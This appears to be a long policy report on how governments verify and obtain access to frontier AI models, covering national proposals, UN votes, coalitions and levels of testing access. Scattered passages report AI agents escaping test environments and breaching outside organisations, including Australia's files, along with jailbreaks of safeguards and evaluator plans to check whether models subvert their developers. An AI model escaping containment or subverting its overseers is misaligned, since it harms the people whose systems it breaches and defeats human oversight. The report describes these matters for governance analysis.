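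Britain's third priority, after safety and transparency, was resilience. The Foreign Secretary argued that even if every model is tested, countries must prepare for misuse by strengthening their cyber defences, infrastructure and financial systems. Britain could do most of this without inspecting anyone, though its cyber defenders would probably want to use the strongest available models to look for vulnerabilities.

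Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to put AI at the centre of the country's G20 presidency in 2027. In *PM speech at UNGA*, Burnham (2026) modelled this plan on the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed principles "which everyone implemented at home in a way that was right for them". If the G20 did the same for AI, American and Chinese officials would each check their own country's developers. That should be easier for Washington to accept than a world regulator, since it leaves lawmaking to national governments, as Kratsios demands.

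It would also provide little verification, because no government could confirm what another had done at home. Another weakness of the comparison with 2008 is that bank supervisors could already demand a bank's books when the crisis came, whereas the American testing body CAISI has no such power over AI companies. The G20 would have to agree that AI supervisors with that power should exist before it could rely on them.

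Burnham described Britain as an "honest broker" and, a moment later, as "America's closest ally". He welcomed Norway's initiative without signing the Call, perhaps to distance himself from a text that Washington dislikes. Chinese officials may doubt that he is neutral. In the same speech he announced an AI defence partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure. *Prime Minister drives global work on artificial intelligence at UNGA* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, celebrated the firing of an American torpedo from an undersea drone built in Plymouth.

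Britain's renewed partnership with Canada shows what it is prepared to do with governments it trusts. According to a government statement in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the two countries will regularly exchange evaluation methods and explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. They will pass sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, their intelligence partnership with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Canada could learn a lot about an American model this way, but China would be unlikely to accept a report from an intelligence partnership as neutral evidence.

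### France: audit foreign models and build one

France wants to examine foreign models and to depend on them less. Macron called for the capacity to audit models and contrasted it with relying on "a handful of private actors", Global Times reported. He also acknowledged that a race to build frontier models had begun and said France meant to take part.

Macron proposes a coalition of countries that don't want to become vassals of either great power. They would pool computing power and investment to develop an open-source frontier model and share it, according to the Russian news agency Interfax. Calea Europeană's *Macron îndeamnă lumea să "rămână fermă" în fața "legii junglei"* (2026), a Romanian report of the speech, quotes him as concluding that "we should not depend on someone else".

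A shared open model would give the coalition's members use access without Washington's permission. Publishing the weights would also provide much of the inspection access, because any government could download the model and test it. But anybody could then remove the safeguards, and the developers couldn't recall the model once people had copied it. An international rule might forbid the release of models that help people make pathogens, and the coalition would then need to test its own model before publishing it and have an outside party confirm the result.

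The project would not end dependence on the United States either. Most advanced AI chips are American designs, so the coalition would probably start by placing a large order with Nvidia, which the US government could block.

Macron has also called for an international AI organisation. According to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, he said at the Élysée Palace that the best models must not end up with a few people who would decide for all of humanity, or lead to a loss of control. The newspaper does not report whether the organisation would have inspectors. In November France led the Élysée's non-binding *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which includes verification among its urgent priorities.

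Macron was giving his last General Assembly speech as president, and France elects his successor in 2027. Some of his rivals support similar measures. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, the candidate of the left-wing party La France insoumise, endorsed the international organisation, and the Socialist leader, Olivier Faure, proposed a public body like the medicines agency to test AI systems before they go on sale.

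### The EU and national security

Von der Leyen has asked for both kinds of access. She asked for use access at the G7 summit and later signed the Call. She has also said that Europe will work with Canada and others on model evaluation, early warnings and AI security, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. But the leaders of only eight of the 27 member states were among the Call's first signatories. As Commission president, she can support an international institution, but she can't commit all the national governments to admitting its inspectors.

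The EU's authority is most clearly limited on national security, which its treaties leave to each member state. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission examine general-purpose models on the European market, but it does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

Suppose a company sells an AI system to hospitals and a modified version to the French army. The EU AI Act covers the hospital system, but the army's version is exempt as long as its only purpose is defence. If the police later use the army's version for ordinary investigations, the Act applies to that use. The EU therefore reconciles oversight with national security by basing the exemption on a system's purpose, regardless of its capability.

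This division makes sense for a law that mainly protects people from unsafe products. It would cause problems in an agreement between rivals, because a model that can break into a power grid is equally dangerous whether a ministry or a software company runs it. If the United States and China copied the European exclusion, inspectors would miss the military models that each side fears most. The Call neither includes nor rules out such an exclusion. France would presumably insist on one for its own armed forces, especially if it builds a frontier model.

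### Canada's board and Australia's break-in

Canada has the most specific idea for a new institution. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, wants a "technology stability board" along the lines of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations. Carney chaired that body from 2011 to 2018. His AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the new board would evaluate models before release to check that they work as intended.

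Solomon's description goes well beyond what the Financial Stability Board does. That board leaves national supervisors to examine individual banks, whereas a board that tested AI models itself would need the models or remote access to them. Canada's proposal is close to Burnham's if it only wants a forum that compares national test results, but Canada is asking for much more than Britain is if the board would have its own testers.

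Nobody had launched the board by late September, and Canada doesn't seem eager to lead it. When reporters asked Solomon about leadership, he pointed to domestic legislation and C$150 million for Bengio's work on safer AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (CityNews, 2026) puts new funding for Canada's AI Safety Institute at C$50 million. The government is putting 32 times as much, C$1.6 billion, into the Canadian developer Cohere, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* Canada would therefore have a financial interest in a company that the board might test.

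Australia has suffered the kind of incident that the Call describes. An OpenAI agent reached its non-public files in June, but Albanese did not tell reporters until 23 September. His signature had appeared on the Call two days earlier, so the public disclosure did not prompt him to sign, though he may have known about the break-in when he did.

The delay strengthens the case for the shared incident reporting that Albanese and the other signatories requested. If OpenAI knew in June, a prompt warning might have helped Hugging Face prepare for July, and reporting rules would help in such cases. If OpenAI found out much later, the problem is probably worse. A company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so somebody outside the company would need to examine the agents' logs.

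Australia's capacity for such work is small. The government announced an AI Safety Institute in December 2025 with A$29.9 million over four years, and Anthropic has agreed to joint safety evaluations with it. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute think tank in Sydney, argues that Australia should build on this and specialise in verification. The Australian government has not adopted this proposal.

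The main argument is that Australia has no frontier developers, so it would gain little from going easy on its own companies or using inspections to learn rivals' methods, as a country that hosts such developers might. Australia also has relevant experience, with 21 stations of the network that monitors for nuclear tests, the third most of any country, and an office in Canberra that already handles nuclear and chemical safeguards. It has 160 data centres, with 90 more in development. The commentary suggests that the government support voluntary trials in these centres, for example to test whether patterns of electricity use reveal that a site is training a model.

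The commentary concedes that an American ally won't look neutral to China. An Australian inspector in Guizhou would work for a government that shares intelligence with the United States, so China would probably accept the inspector only as part of a multinational team, if at all. The trials avoid this problem. If Australian engineers published a power-monitoring method along with their failed attempts to fool it, Chinese engineers could repeat the work without trusting Australia.

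### Japan and South Korea

The evidence on Japan is limited. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), a Lebanese report that reads like a machine translation, covers remarks by the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, after the Paris meeting in November. She wanted more exchanges between countries on assessing risks, citing the expertise of Japan's AI safety institute, and stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. That would suit a government that wants to learn from foreign tests but doesn't want to argue with Washington about a common regulator. Global News lists Japan as an endorser of the Paris text, but BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* does not.

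South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke to the General Assembly mostly about inequality. He promised a global AI hub to bring together international organisations, development banks, companies and universities, and to apply AI to problems such as climate change and food security. This proposal concerns access to using AI, and the reported part of his speech contains no request to inspect anyone's models.

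### How much leverage do they have?

These governments want oversight of models that companies mostly build in other countries. If they press too hard, Washington could restrict their supply of models or chips. In June, it showed it was willing to cut off models by barring foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest ones. The United States is also the main military ally of the other NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

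Britain's best asset is its AI Security Institute, which Burnham says works "hand in glove" with the United States and the leading developers. Good testers are scarce and companies may learn something useful from them, so Britain has a real say in how companies test their models, and perhaps in which tests become international standards. But developers give the institute access voluntarily, and another order like the one in June could shut out British testers unless Washington made an exception. Findings that Britain could publish only with American permission would also be of little use to third countries.

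The EU's market of about 450 million people gives it leverage over AI developers. Those that want to sell there have to obey the AI Act, and the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a civil rights group in Berlin, thinks governments should use such powers now. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a global agreement would take years, while the EU and the United States could already hold developers liable under European law and existing laws against hacking. He expects the threat of prison for executives, or fines in the billions, to quickly end irresponsible behaviour.

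He is right that enforcement can start sooner than a treaty. Macron has proposed using the market in a similar way for products that children use. He said that suppliers should have to prove the benefits they claim and allow independent assessment of the risks, according to TRT Haber's *Macron'dan çocukları korumak için yapay zeka modellerinin incelenmesi çağrısı*. But market rules do little to control a model that a company keeps for itself. They are also weak when the US has already forbidden the sale, since the EU can't threaten to exclude a product that Europeans aren't allowed to buy.

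In theory, the supply chain gives US partners the most power. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the specialised memory that AI chips need, and Japanese companies supply essential chemicals and equipment. If these three countries jointly refused to supply anyone who rejected inspections, frontier AI development would eventually slow everywhere.

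They would struggle to carry out the threat. The refusal would hurt their own companies first, and it would take years to affect the models, because developers could keep using the chips they already have. ASML also couldn't easily single out one AI developer, since it sells to chipmakers that serve all of them. Washington could retaliate too, because ASML's best machines use a light source made in San Diego, and the United States claims legal control over many foreign products that contain its technology. The best-known use of this leverage so far was in 2023, when the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China after American pressure.

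## What do other states want, and which coalitions have formed?

Most countries have no frontier developer and no company as hard to replace as ASML. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported in July 2026 that the United States had roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15% (cited in Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, a Brookings Institution briefing). All other countries, including Japan and those in Europe, shared the remaining tenth.

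Many of these countries have also had little part in writing the rules. The World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025) cites a UN report that found 118 countries were not party to any significant international initiative on AI governance. Their leaders now talk about AI often. The Center on International Cooperation cites a count of 128 speeches out of 194 that mentioned AI at September's general debate. That count is little guide to what these countries want, because a speech that mentions AI in passing counts the same as one that calls for inspections of AI developers.

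Consultations before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July, drew over 1,500 written submissions, according to Tanner and colleagues. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building (help with things like infrastructure and skills). Most other groups put safety first.

### Computing power, data and a say in the rules

The most detailed list of requests comes from BRICS, an 11-member group of emerging economies that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. In a July 2025 statement on AI governance, BRICS leaders asked for a central role for the UN, with meaningful participation by developing countries. They wanted access to AI technology and its "critical components", fewer financial barriers to research, and fair access to good data. They also wanted each country to be free to write its own AI laws. In September 2026 they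 committed to implementing the statement, according to Mint's *BRICS leaders call for wider AI access, stronger global cooperation* (2026).

A hospital in Ethiopia that wants AI to help read X-rays needs reliable electricity, a model it can afford, and training data that includes patients like its own. It also needs assurance that a foreign government won't suddenly cut off the service. That worry became more realistic in June, when the United States banned foreign use of Anthropic's newest models.

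Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, is especially critical of the companies. He told the General Assembly in September that a handful of them were promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and bypassing the UN and its scientific panel, Global Times reported. He called it an "unforgivable historical omission" not to regulate them. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, focuses more on who makes the decisions. He wants developing countries to go from "rule-taker" to "rule-shaper", according to allAfrica's *BRICS Summit Backs Stronger Global South Voice* (2026). Both countries also want a greater role in the Security Council, the only UN body that could order checks on a state. China and Russia repeated their support for this in the *BRICS Declaration 2026* (2026).

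African governments have similar priorities. The African Union's continental AI strategy, which its members endorsed in 2024, emphasises skills, data and computing infrastructure. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, helped launch a UN-backed commission in July 2026 that aims first to help the 2.2 billion people still offline, who would gain little from a right to audit frontier models.

Some of these requests bear on verification. According to a commentary from the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, regulators lose the power to audit or modify AI systems that companies train and host abroad. This is partly right. If Kenya ran an open-weight model in Nairobi, Kenyan officials could test it as thoroughly as they liked, but they still wouldn't know what data the developer had used or whether the developer had kept a more capable version at home.

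Control over data could also hinder an investigation. If an AI agent misbehaved in a Brazilian hospital, foreign experts would want its full logs, which might contain patients' records. Brazil could reasonably refuse to send the logs abroad, so the experts would have to work in Brazil or accept an edited copy.

In their statement, the BRICS leaders call for "independent audit mechanisms", but only in a passage about bias. China and Russia accepted this wording, so both have endorsed independent audits in principle for at least one narrow purpose. An auditor could check whether a bank's software treats Black and white applicants equally without seeing a frontier model's weights or visiting a data centre. The leaders did not specify whether the auditor should be independent of the government as well as the company, and they limited the whole statement to civilian AI.

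### Two votes at the General Assembly

On 26 August 2025, the Assembly adopted the resolution creating the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue (Digital Policy Alert, *UN General Assembly adopted resolution on establishment of Independent International Scientific Panel*). No state demanded a recorded vote on it, but the United States demanded one on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members.

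The UN General Assembly appointed an artificial intelligence panel by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the 193 members did not vote. The United States cited sovereignty and called the panel and another new body a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, regretted the vote and asked for international frameworks that guarantee developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance.

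It is risky to infer a state's view of the panel from its vote alone. Ukraine abstained, but its representative supported the panel and objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to Russian state institutions and a state-owned bank.

The second vote, in November 2026, was much closer. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57. Russian reports give 42 abstentions, but EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), citing a UN press release, gives 47. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored the draft. Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Iran and Qatar voted for it, according to the Russian news site Nakanune (2026).

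According to its title, the Russian draft supports the work of the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which most Western governments also support. The EU welcomed the panel in February, but it and the United States objected to the Russian text. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state media outlet Sputnik, says that the draft calls for wider access for developing countries and opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and corporations. Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, said that Western countries had particularly resisted technology sharing and development assistance. This is Russia's account of its opponents' motives, and some opponents may have disliked Russia's sponsorship more than the text. Two AI resolutions in 2024, one led by the United States and the other by China, passed without a vote.

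The draft would not restrict Russia's own armed forces, because it excludes military uses. Another Russian site, 72news (2026), reports that Russia's ambassador to the UN saw no reason for additional limits on military AI. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

### The Paris and New Delhi declarations

At the Paris summit in February 2025, 58 countries endorsed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable AI", but the United States and Britain declined. A year later both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, along with China and Russia, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026). The New Delhi Declaration initially had the backing of 88 countries and international organisations, and the total soon rose to 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration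 on AI Impact* (2026).

The New Delhi text probably attracted such different governments because it requires little of them. In the version published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, the governments "take note of" a charter on access to basic AI resources that they describe as voluntary and non-binding. Fortune (2026) called the week "big on investment, thinner on binding commitments".

The declaration comes closest to verification with its Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices (The Week, 2026). A health ministry in Senegal, for example, could use a test from the collection on a chatbot it was considering buying, but the collection would not entitle it to inspect a model that the developer had not released.

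### Pax Silica and the Gulf states

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has been building Pax Silica, a coalition around the AI supply chain. Seven countries signed the first declaration: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates joined next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and India signed on 20 February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026). Ten more partners joined in June, including the EU, Argentina and Kazakhstan. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from an American think tank, lists 25 signatories by August.

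A separate AI Opportunity Statement commits its 35 signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). This is the closest any of these coalitions has come to opposing outside checks, although a government could favour light regulation at home and still want to know what a rival is training.

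On 15 November ten of the Pax Silica countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They agreed that it is important to protect sensitive technologies from theft and from "undue access, influence, or control", and to guard the ports, networks and energy systems that AI depends on. The text doesn't mention inspections, and although a Chinese inspector in an American-equipped data centre might look much like undue access, a visit agreed by treaty would not be unauthorised. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the following week, according to UA.News' *US and nine countries sign declaration on AI supply chain security*.

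The UAE gets computing capacity from its partnership with the United States. The two governments announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in 2025 and held the first meeting of a joint working group on AI in April 2026, according to The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026).

That campus would matter a great deal to anyone checking a limit on training. In the worked example above, a site drawing 45 megawatts needed 90 days to reach 10^26 operations. A 5,000-megawatt campus using the same chips for a single job would need less than a day. Even if the United States and China agreed to inspect each other, they would want some assurance about Abu Dhabi, where either country's developers might rent chips. The United Arab Emirates' consent could therefore be essential, even though it has no leading developer of its own.

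### The network of AI institutes

Government testers have their own coalition, which the United States launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

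Members compare testing methods and try them out together. This is useful preparation for verification because, if two institutes get different scores from the same model, it's much better to find out why in a joint exercise than during a dispute. But their first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, so they didn't need inspection access. Membership does not oblige any country to let the others test an unreleased model.

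Kenya was the only African country among the network's ten founders, which included neither China nor India. At a discussion that Brookings helped organise in July 2026, participants generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond these institutes. For a country outside the network, such evaluators might be the only source of test results that doesn't depend on a developer or a foreign government.

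### The coalitions compared

| Grouping | Members | Stated view on verification | Stated view on access | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group of 77 and China | More than 130 developing countries | None in its February 2026 statement | Fair inclusion in shaping AI governance | None |
| BRICS statement, July 2025 | 11 | Independent audits for bias | Every country has a right to develop and use AI | None |
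| Paris declaration, February 2025 | 58 countries | No inspections | Inclusive AI | None |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations | Shared testing tools | Voluntary charter on basic AI resources | None |
| Russian draft, November 2026 | 79 votes in favour | None reported | Wider access for developing countries; no monopolies | A recommendation, if the Assembly adopts it |
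| Pax Silica declaration | 25 by August 2026 | None reported; the focus is supply chains | Access among trusted partners | None |
| AI Opportunity Statement | 35 | None reported; growth over strict regulation | Wider access to AI | None |
| Network of AI institutes | 10 founders | Common methods and joint tests | Not its subject | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 22 first signatories | Independent evaluators and an institution to "enable verification" | No wider gap in access to AI's benefits | None |
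| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 signatories by November 2026 | Not among its functions | Matches countries that need technology with suppliers | A treaty, once in force |

So the only treaty among them provides for no checks, and the text that asks for the most verification isn't binding.

### Who sides with whom depends on the question

India and Qatar both signed the American-led San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and voted for Russia's draft nine days later. They have some reason to support both, since Pax Silica may help them obtain chips and investment, and a larger UN role would give them more say in the rules. However, the draft opposes keeping AI in the hands of a few countries, while the San Francisco signatories want to keep sensitive technology away from countries they don't trust.

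The smaller states are just as hard to sort into camps. Costa Rica led the negotiations on the scientific panel with Spain, and El Salvador co-chaired the Global Dialogue. Costa Rica and El Salvador both joined Pax Silica in June, four months after the United States called the panel and the Dialogue an overreach. Georgia associated itself with the EU's statement welcoming the panel's members, and in July signed up to China's new organisation. Of the seven founders of Pax Silica, only the United States voted against the panel's members.

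Negotiators should ask each state about each issue separately. Brazil agreed with China in November that developing countries need wider access to AI, but Lula's demand to regulate big technology companies is close to what many Europeans want. Brazil could plausibly support independent audits of frontier models with Europe and oppose American export restrictions with China. If European governments treated Brazil as part of a Chinese bloc, they might never ask it about audits.

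### Why a signature says little about inspectors

A government can endorse a declaration without changing anything at home, but admitting inspectors requires much more of it. Officials have to decide which buildings the inspectors may enter and what they may copy, and may need a law that obliges private companies to cooperate. The diplomats who sign a declaration on inclusive AI usually don't control the military data centres that inspectors might ask to see.

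Inspections would also burden some states much more than others. Most of the 91 signatories of the New Delhi Declaration have no frontier developer, so they could support inspections of such companies without exposing their own secrets. Their support would still help, because it could make a refusal by Washington or Beijing more embarrassing. But it wouldn't show how they would respond if inspectors wanted to search their own territory for undeclared chips.

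A government can refuse to sign an AI declaration without opposing checks. Britain already had one of the world's most experienced government teams for testing frontier models when it declined to sign the Paris declaration. It said it declined partly because the text did not adequately address national security.

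## How do governments obtain access to frontier models?

A government has three main ways to examine a frontier model that somebody else built. It can reach an agreement with the developer, use a law that compels the developer to cooperate, or rely on outside evaluators to whom the developer has given access. Each of these could provide access ranging from an ordinary customer account to, in principle, a copy of the weights. Britain's testers gained much of their experience through access that developers allowed them.

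### Levels of access

| Access | What a government can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product answers an ordinary customer, and whether simple tricks get past its safeguards | What the model could do without the safeguards |
| Interface with safeguards reduced for testers | Much more of what the model can do, such as whether it can break into a simulated network | How well the version on sale resists misuse |
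| Testing before release | The same things, early enough to change or delay the release | What the model did inside the company before the tests, or how later updates behave |
| Internal reasoning or training records | Whether the model wrote that it suspected a test, or whether training rewarded bad behaviour | Whether the records are complete, or whether the written reasoning reveals everything that influenced the model |
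| Weights examined on the developer's premises | What the model does after retraining removes its refusals, and something of its inner workings | Whether the developer has a different model elsewhere |
| Possession of the weights | All that tests of the model can reveal, in private and for as long as the government likes | How the developer trained the model, or what else it has built |

A model's public interface can reveal little about what the model can do. With Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, small AI systems called classifiers screen requests for danger. When they block a question about hacking, Anthropic's servers send it to an older model, Opus 4.8. A foreign ministry with an ordinary account would therefore learn how strict the classifiers are and how Opus 4.8 answers, but not much about Fable's own hacking ability.

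Testing before release mainly concerns when officials get access to a model. Officials who test a model early with every safeguard on might learn less than they would from a later test without safeguards. When a government possesses the model, the developer can't see what testers ask, as it can at the earlier levels of access. This matters to a government whose questions about nuclear weapons are secret.

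At every level of access, a worrying result is better evidence than a reassuring one. If a model breaks into a simulated network, testers know that it can do so under those conditions, but if it fails, another team might get it to succeed with better prompts. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the specific settings tested.

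### Voluntary agreements

The American and British institutes rely on developers' consent. An executive order that Trump signed in June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners, according to *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* (Gold, 2026).

In Britain, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the AI Security Institute (AISI) was one of the few organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. According to Hansard, the record of Parliament, the government used what it learned to advise companies and regulators on their cyber defences.

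The minister added that AISI publishes findings so that others can address the risks. One example is a blog post on what the institute called "unsanctioned agent behaviour" with Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The post followed Anthropic's admission that agents had escaped from test environments and breached other organisations. Governments without their own testers can learn from such posts, but only what AISI chooses to publish.

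In the Lords debate, one peer said that AISI had used early access to find ways around the safeguards of Mythos and Fable before their launch, including weaknesses that could let someone extract instructions for making dangerous substances. The minister did not confirm those details in reply.

Knowing about a model's dangers doesn't give Britain the power to stop its release. The peer complained that Anthropic had released the models anyway, and asked for a legal power to delay or prevent such releases. The minister replied that AISI had tested the models and that existing regulators were best placed to handle risks in their sectors.

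Outsiders can't always tell which models AISI has tested. In a written answer in January 2026, the minister Kanishka Narayan declined to provide a "running commentary" to a member of Parliament who had asked about recent models from four American developers. A foreign government that sees no British report on a model therefore can't tell whether AISI found nothing alarming, kept its findings private or never got access.

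Sometimes AISI doesn't get access. IT Pro, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute for testing, though it gave access to similar American organisations. British officials reportedly feared a wider protectionist shift among American companies. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release.

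By 25 September, AISI faced losing early access to further models from OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts this as Anthropic's second refusal within a month and describes a reported White House request that American agencies test new models first. If the US only wants to test first, Britain might lose a few weeks of access, but those may be the weeks in which a developer can still change the model.

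### The EU's legal powers

The European Commission has powers that AISI lacks. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model on the European market to provide technical documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the provider has obeyed the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model itself, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a serious risk at European level, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

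The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can fine a company that supplies misleading information or refuses access.

If the AI Office doubted a developer's claim that its model can't help a novice make a nerve agent, it would send the developer a request stating the legal basis, the purpose, the information it wants and a deadline. The developer might respond with test results only for the model with its safeguards on. The AI Office could then demand to run its own tests and appoint independent experts to carry them out.

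Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The AI Office could argue that this wording covers an interface with fewer safeguards, or even an examination of the weights. But the article doesn't mention weights, so a developer would probably fight a demand for a copy of them.

American law could also block the AI Office's access to models. The US order that restricted Mythos and Fable in June covered all foreign nationals, which would include most of the Office's staff. A developer under a similar order might have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties, unless the US government licensed it to give the Office access.

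### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei promised to bring independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. With this access, they could find the cause of an accident even if tests of the finished model would miss it.

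Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025. Other evaluators have published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Their concern is reasonable, because a consultant that could lose a much larger contract has a reason to soften a bad finding.

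The companies and evaluators then argued over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported that both companies were seeking strict control over reports as late as 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information but not to approve the full text.

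Around the same time, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed their account. Either way, evaluators need a company's staff to feel safe talking to them, and one of the dismissed employees wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to do so.

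On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms for Apollo, which will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether

- training gave the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions
- demanding tests can provoke such behaviour
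- models have attempted it during internal use
- monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI will provide Apollo with selected models, including unreleased ones, along with relevant training data and records of suspicious behaviour. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

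Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but thinks the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised. By that standard he is right, since Apollo starts with material that OpenAI has selected, whereas an employee could follow an unexpected lead more freely. The right to report a refusal is still valuable, because a government can learn from the report where evidence is missing, and an AI institute could then ask OpenAI about the missing evidence.

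### The June 2026 suspension

Governments can also lose access that their citizens and testers already have. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic not to give either version without a licence to foreign nationals, wherever they were. He threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026), which republished a Bloomberg report. The order covered "deemed exports", meaning that showing the technology to a foreigner inside the United States counted as exporting it. A French engineer at Anthropic's offices therefore lost access.

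Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both versions for everyone, including Americans. The legal commentary *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (Mondaq, 2026) calls the episode the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

Lutnick's letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic said that evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that it believed the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

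Anthropic repeated the work with other models and reported that many less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If this is accurate, the order kept foreigners from something they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic badly wanted its products back on sale, and the officials who issued the order may have had other evidence.

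Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned Lutnick about this in a letter of 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They understood that he had used an "is informed" notice, which imposes a licence requirement on a company directly, without a general rule. They asked for the technical evaluations behind his decision and asked whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same capability.

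#### Reactions abroad

Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that the order also shut out cyber defenders in partner countries. Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, said that British researchers had been studying the model and British hospitals had been piloting it, according to Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*. National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access* reported that some Glasswing members could keep using an older version, Mythos Preview.

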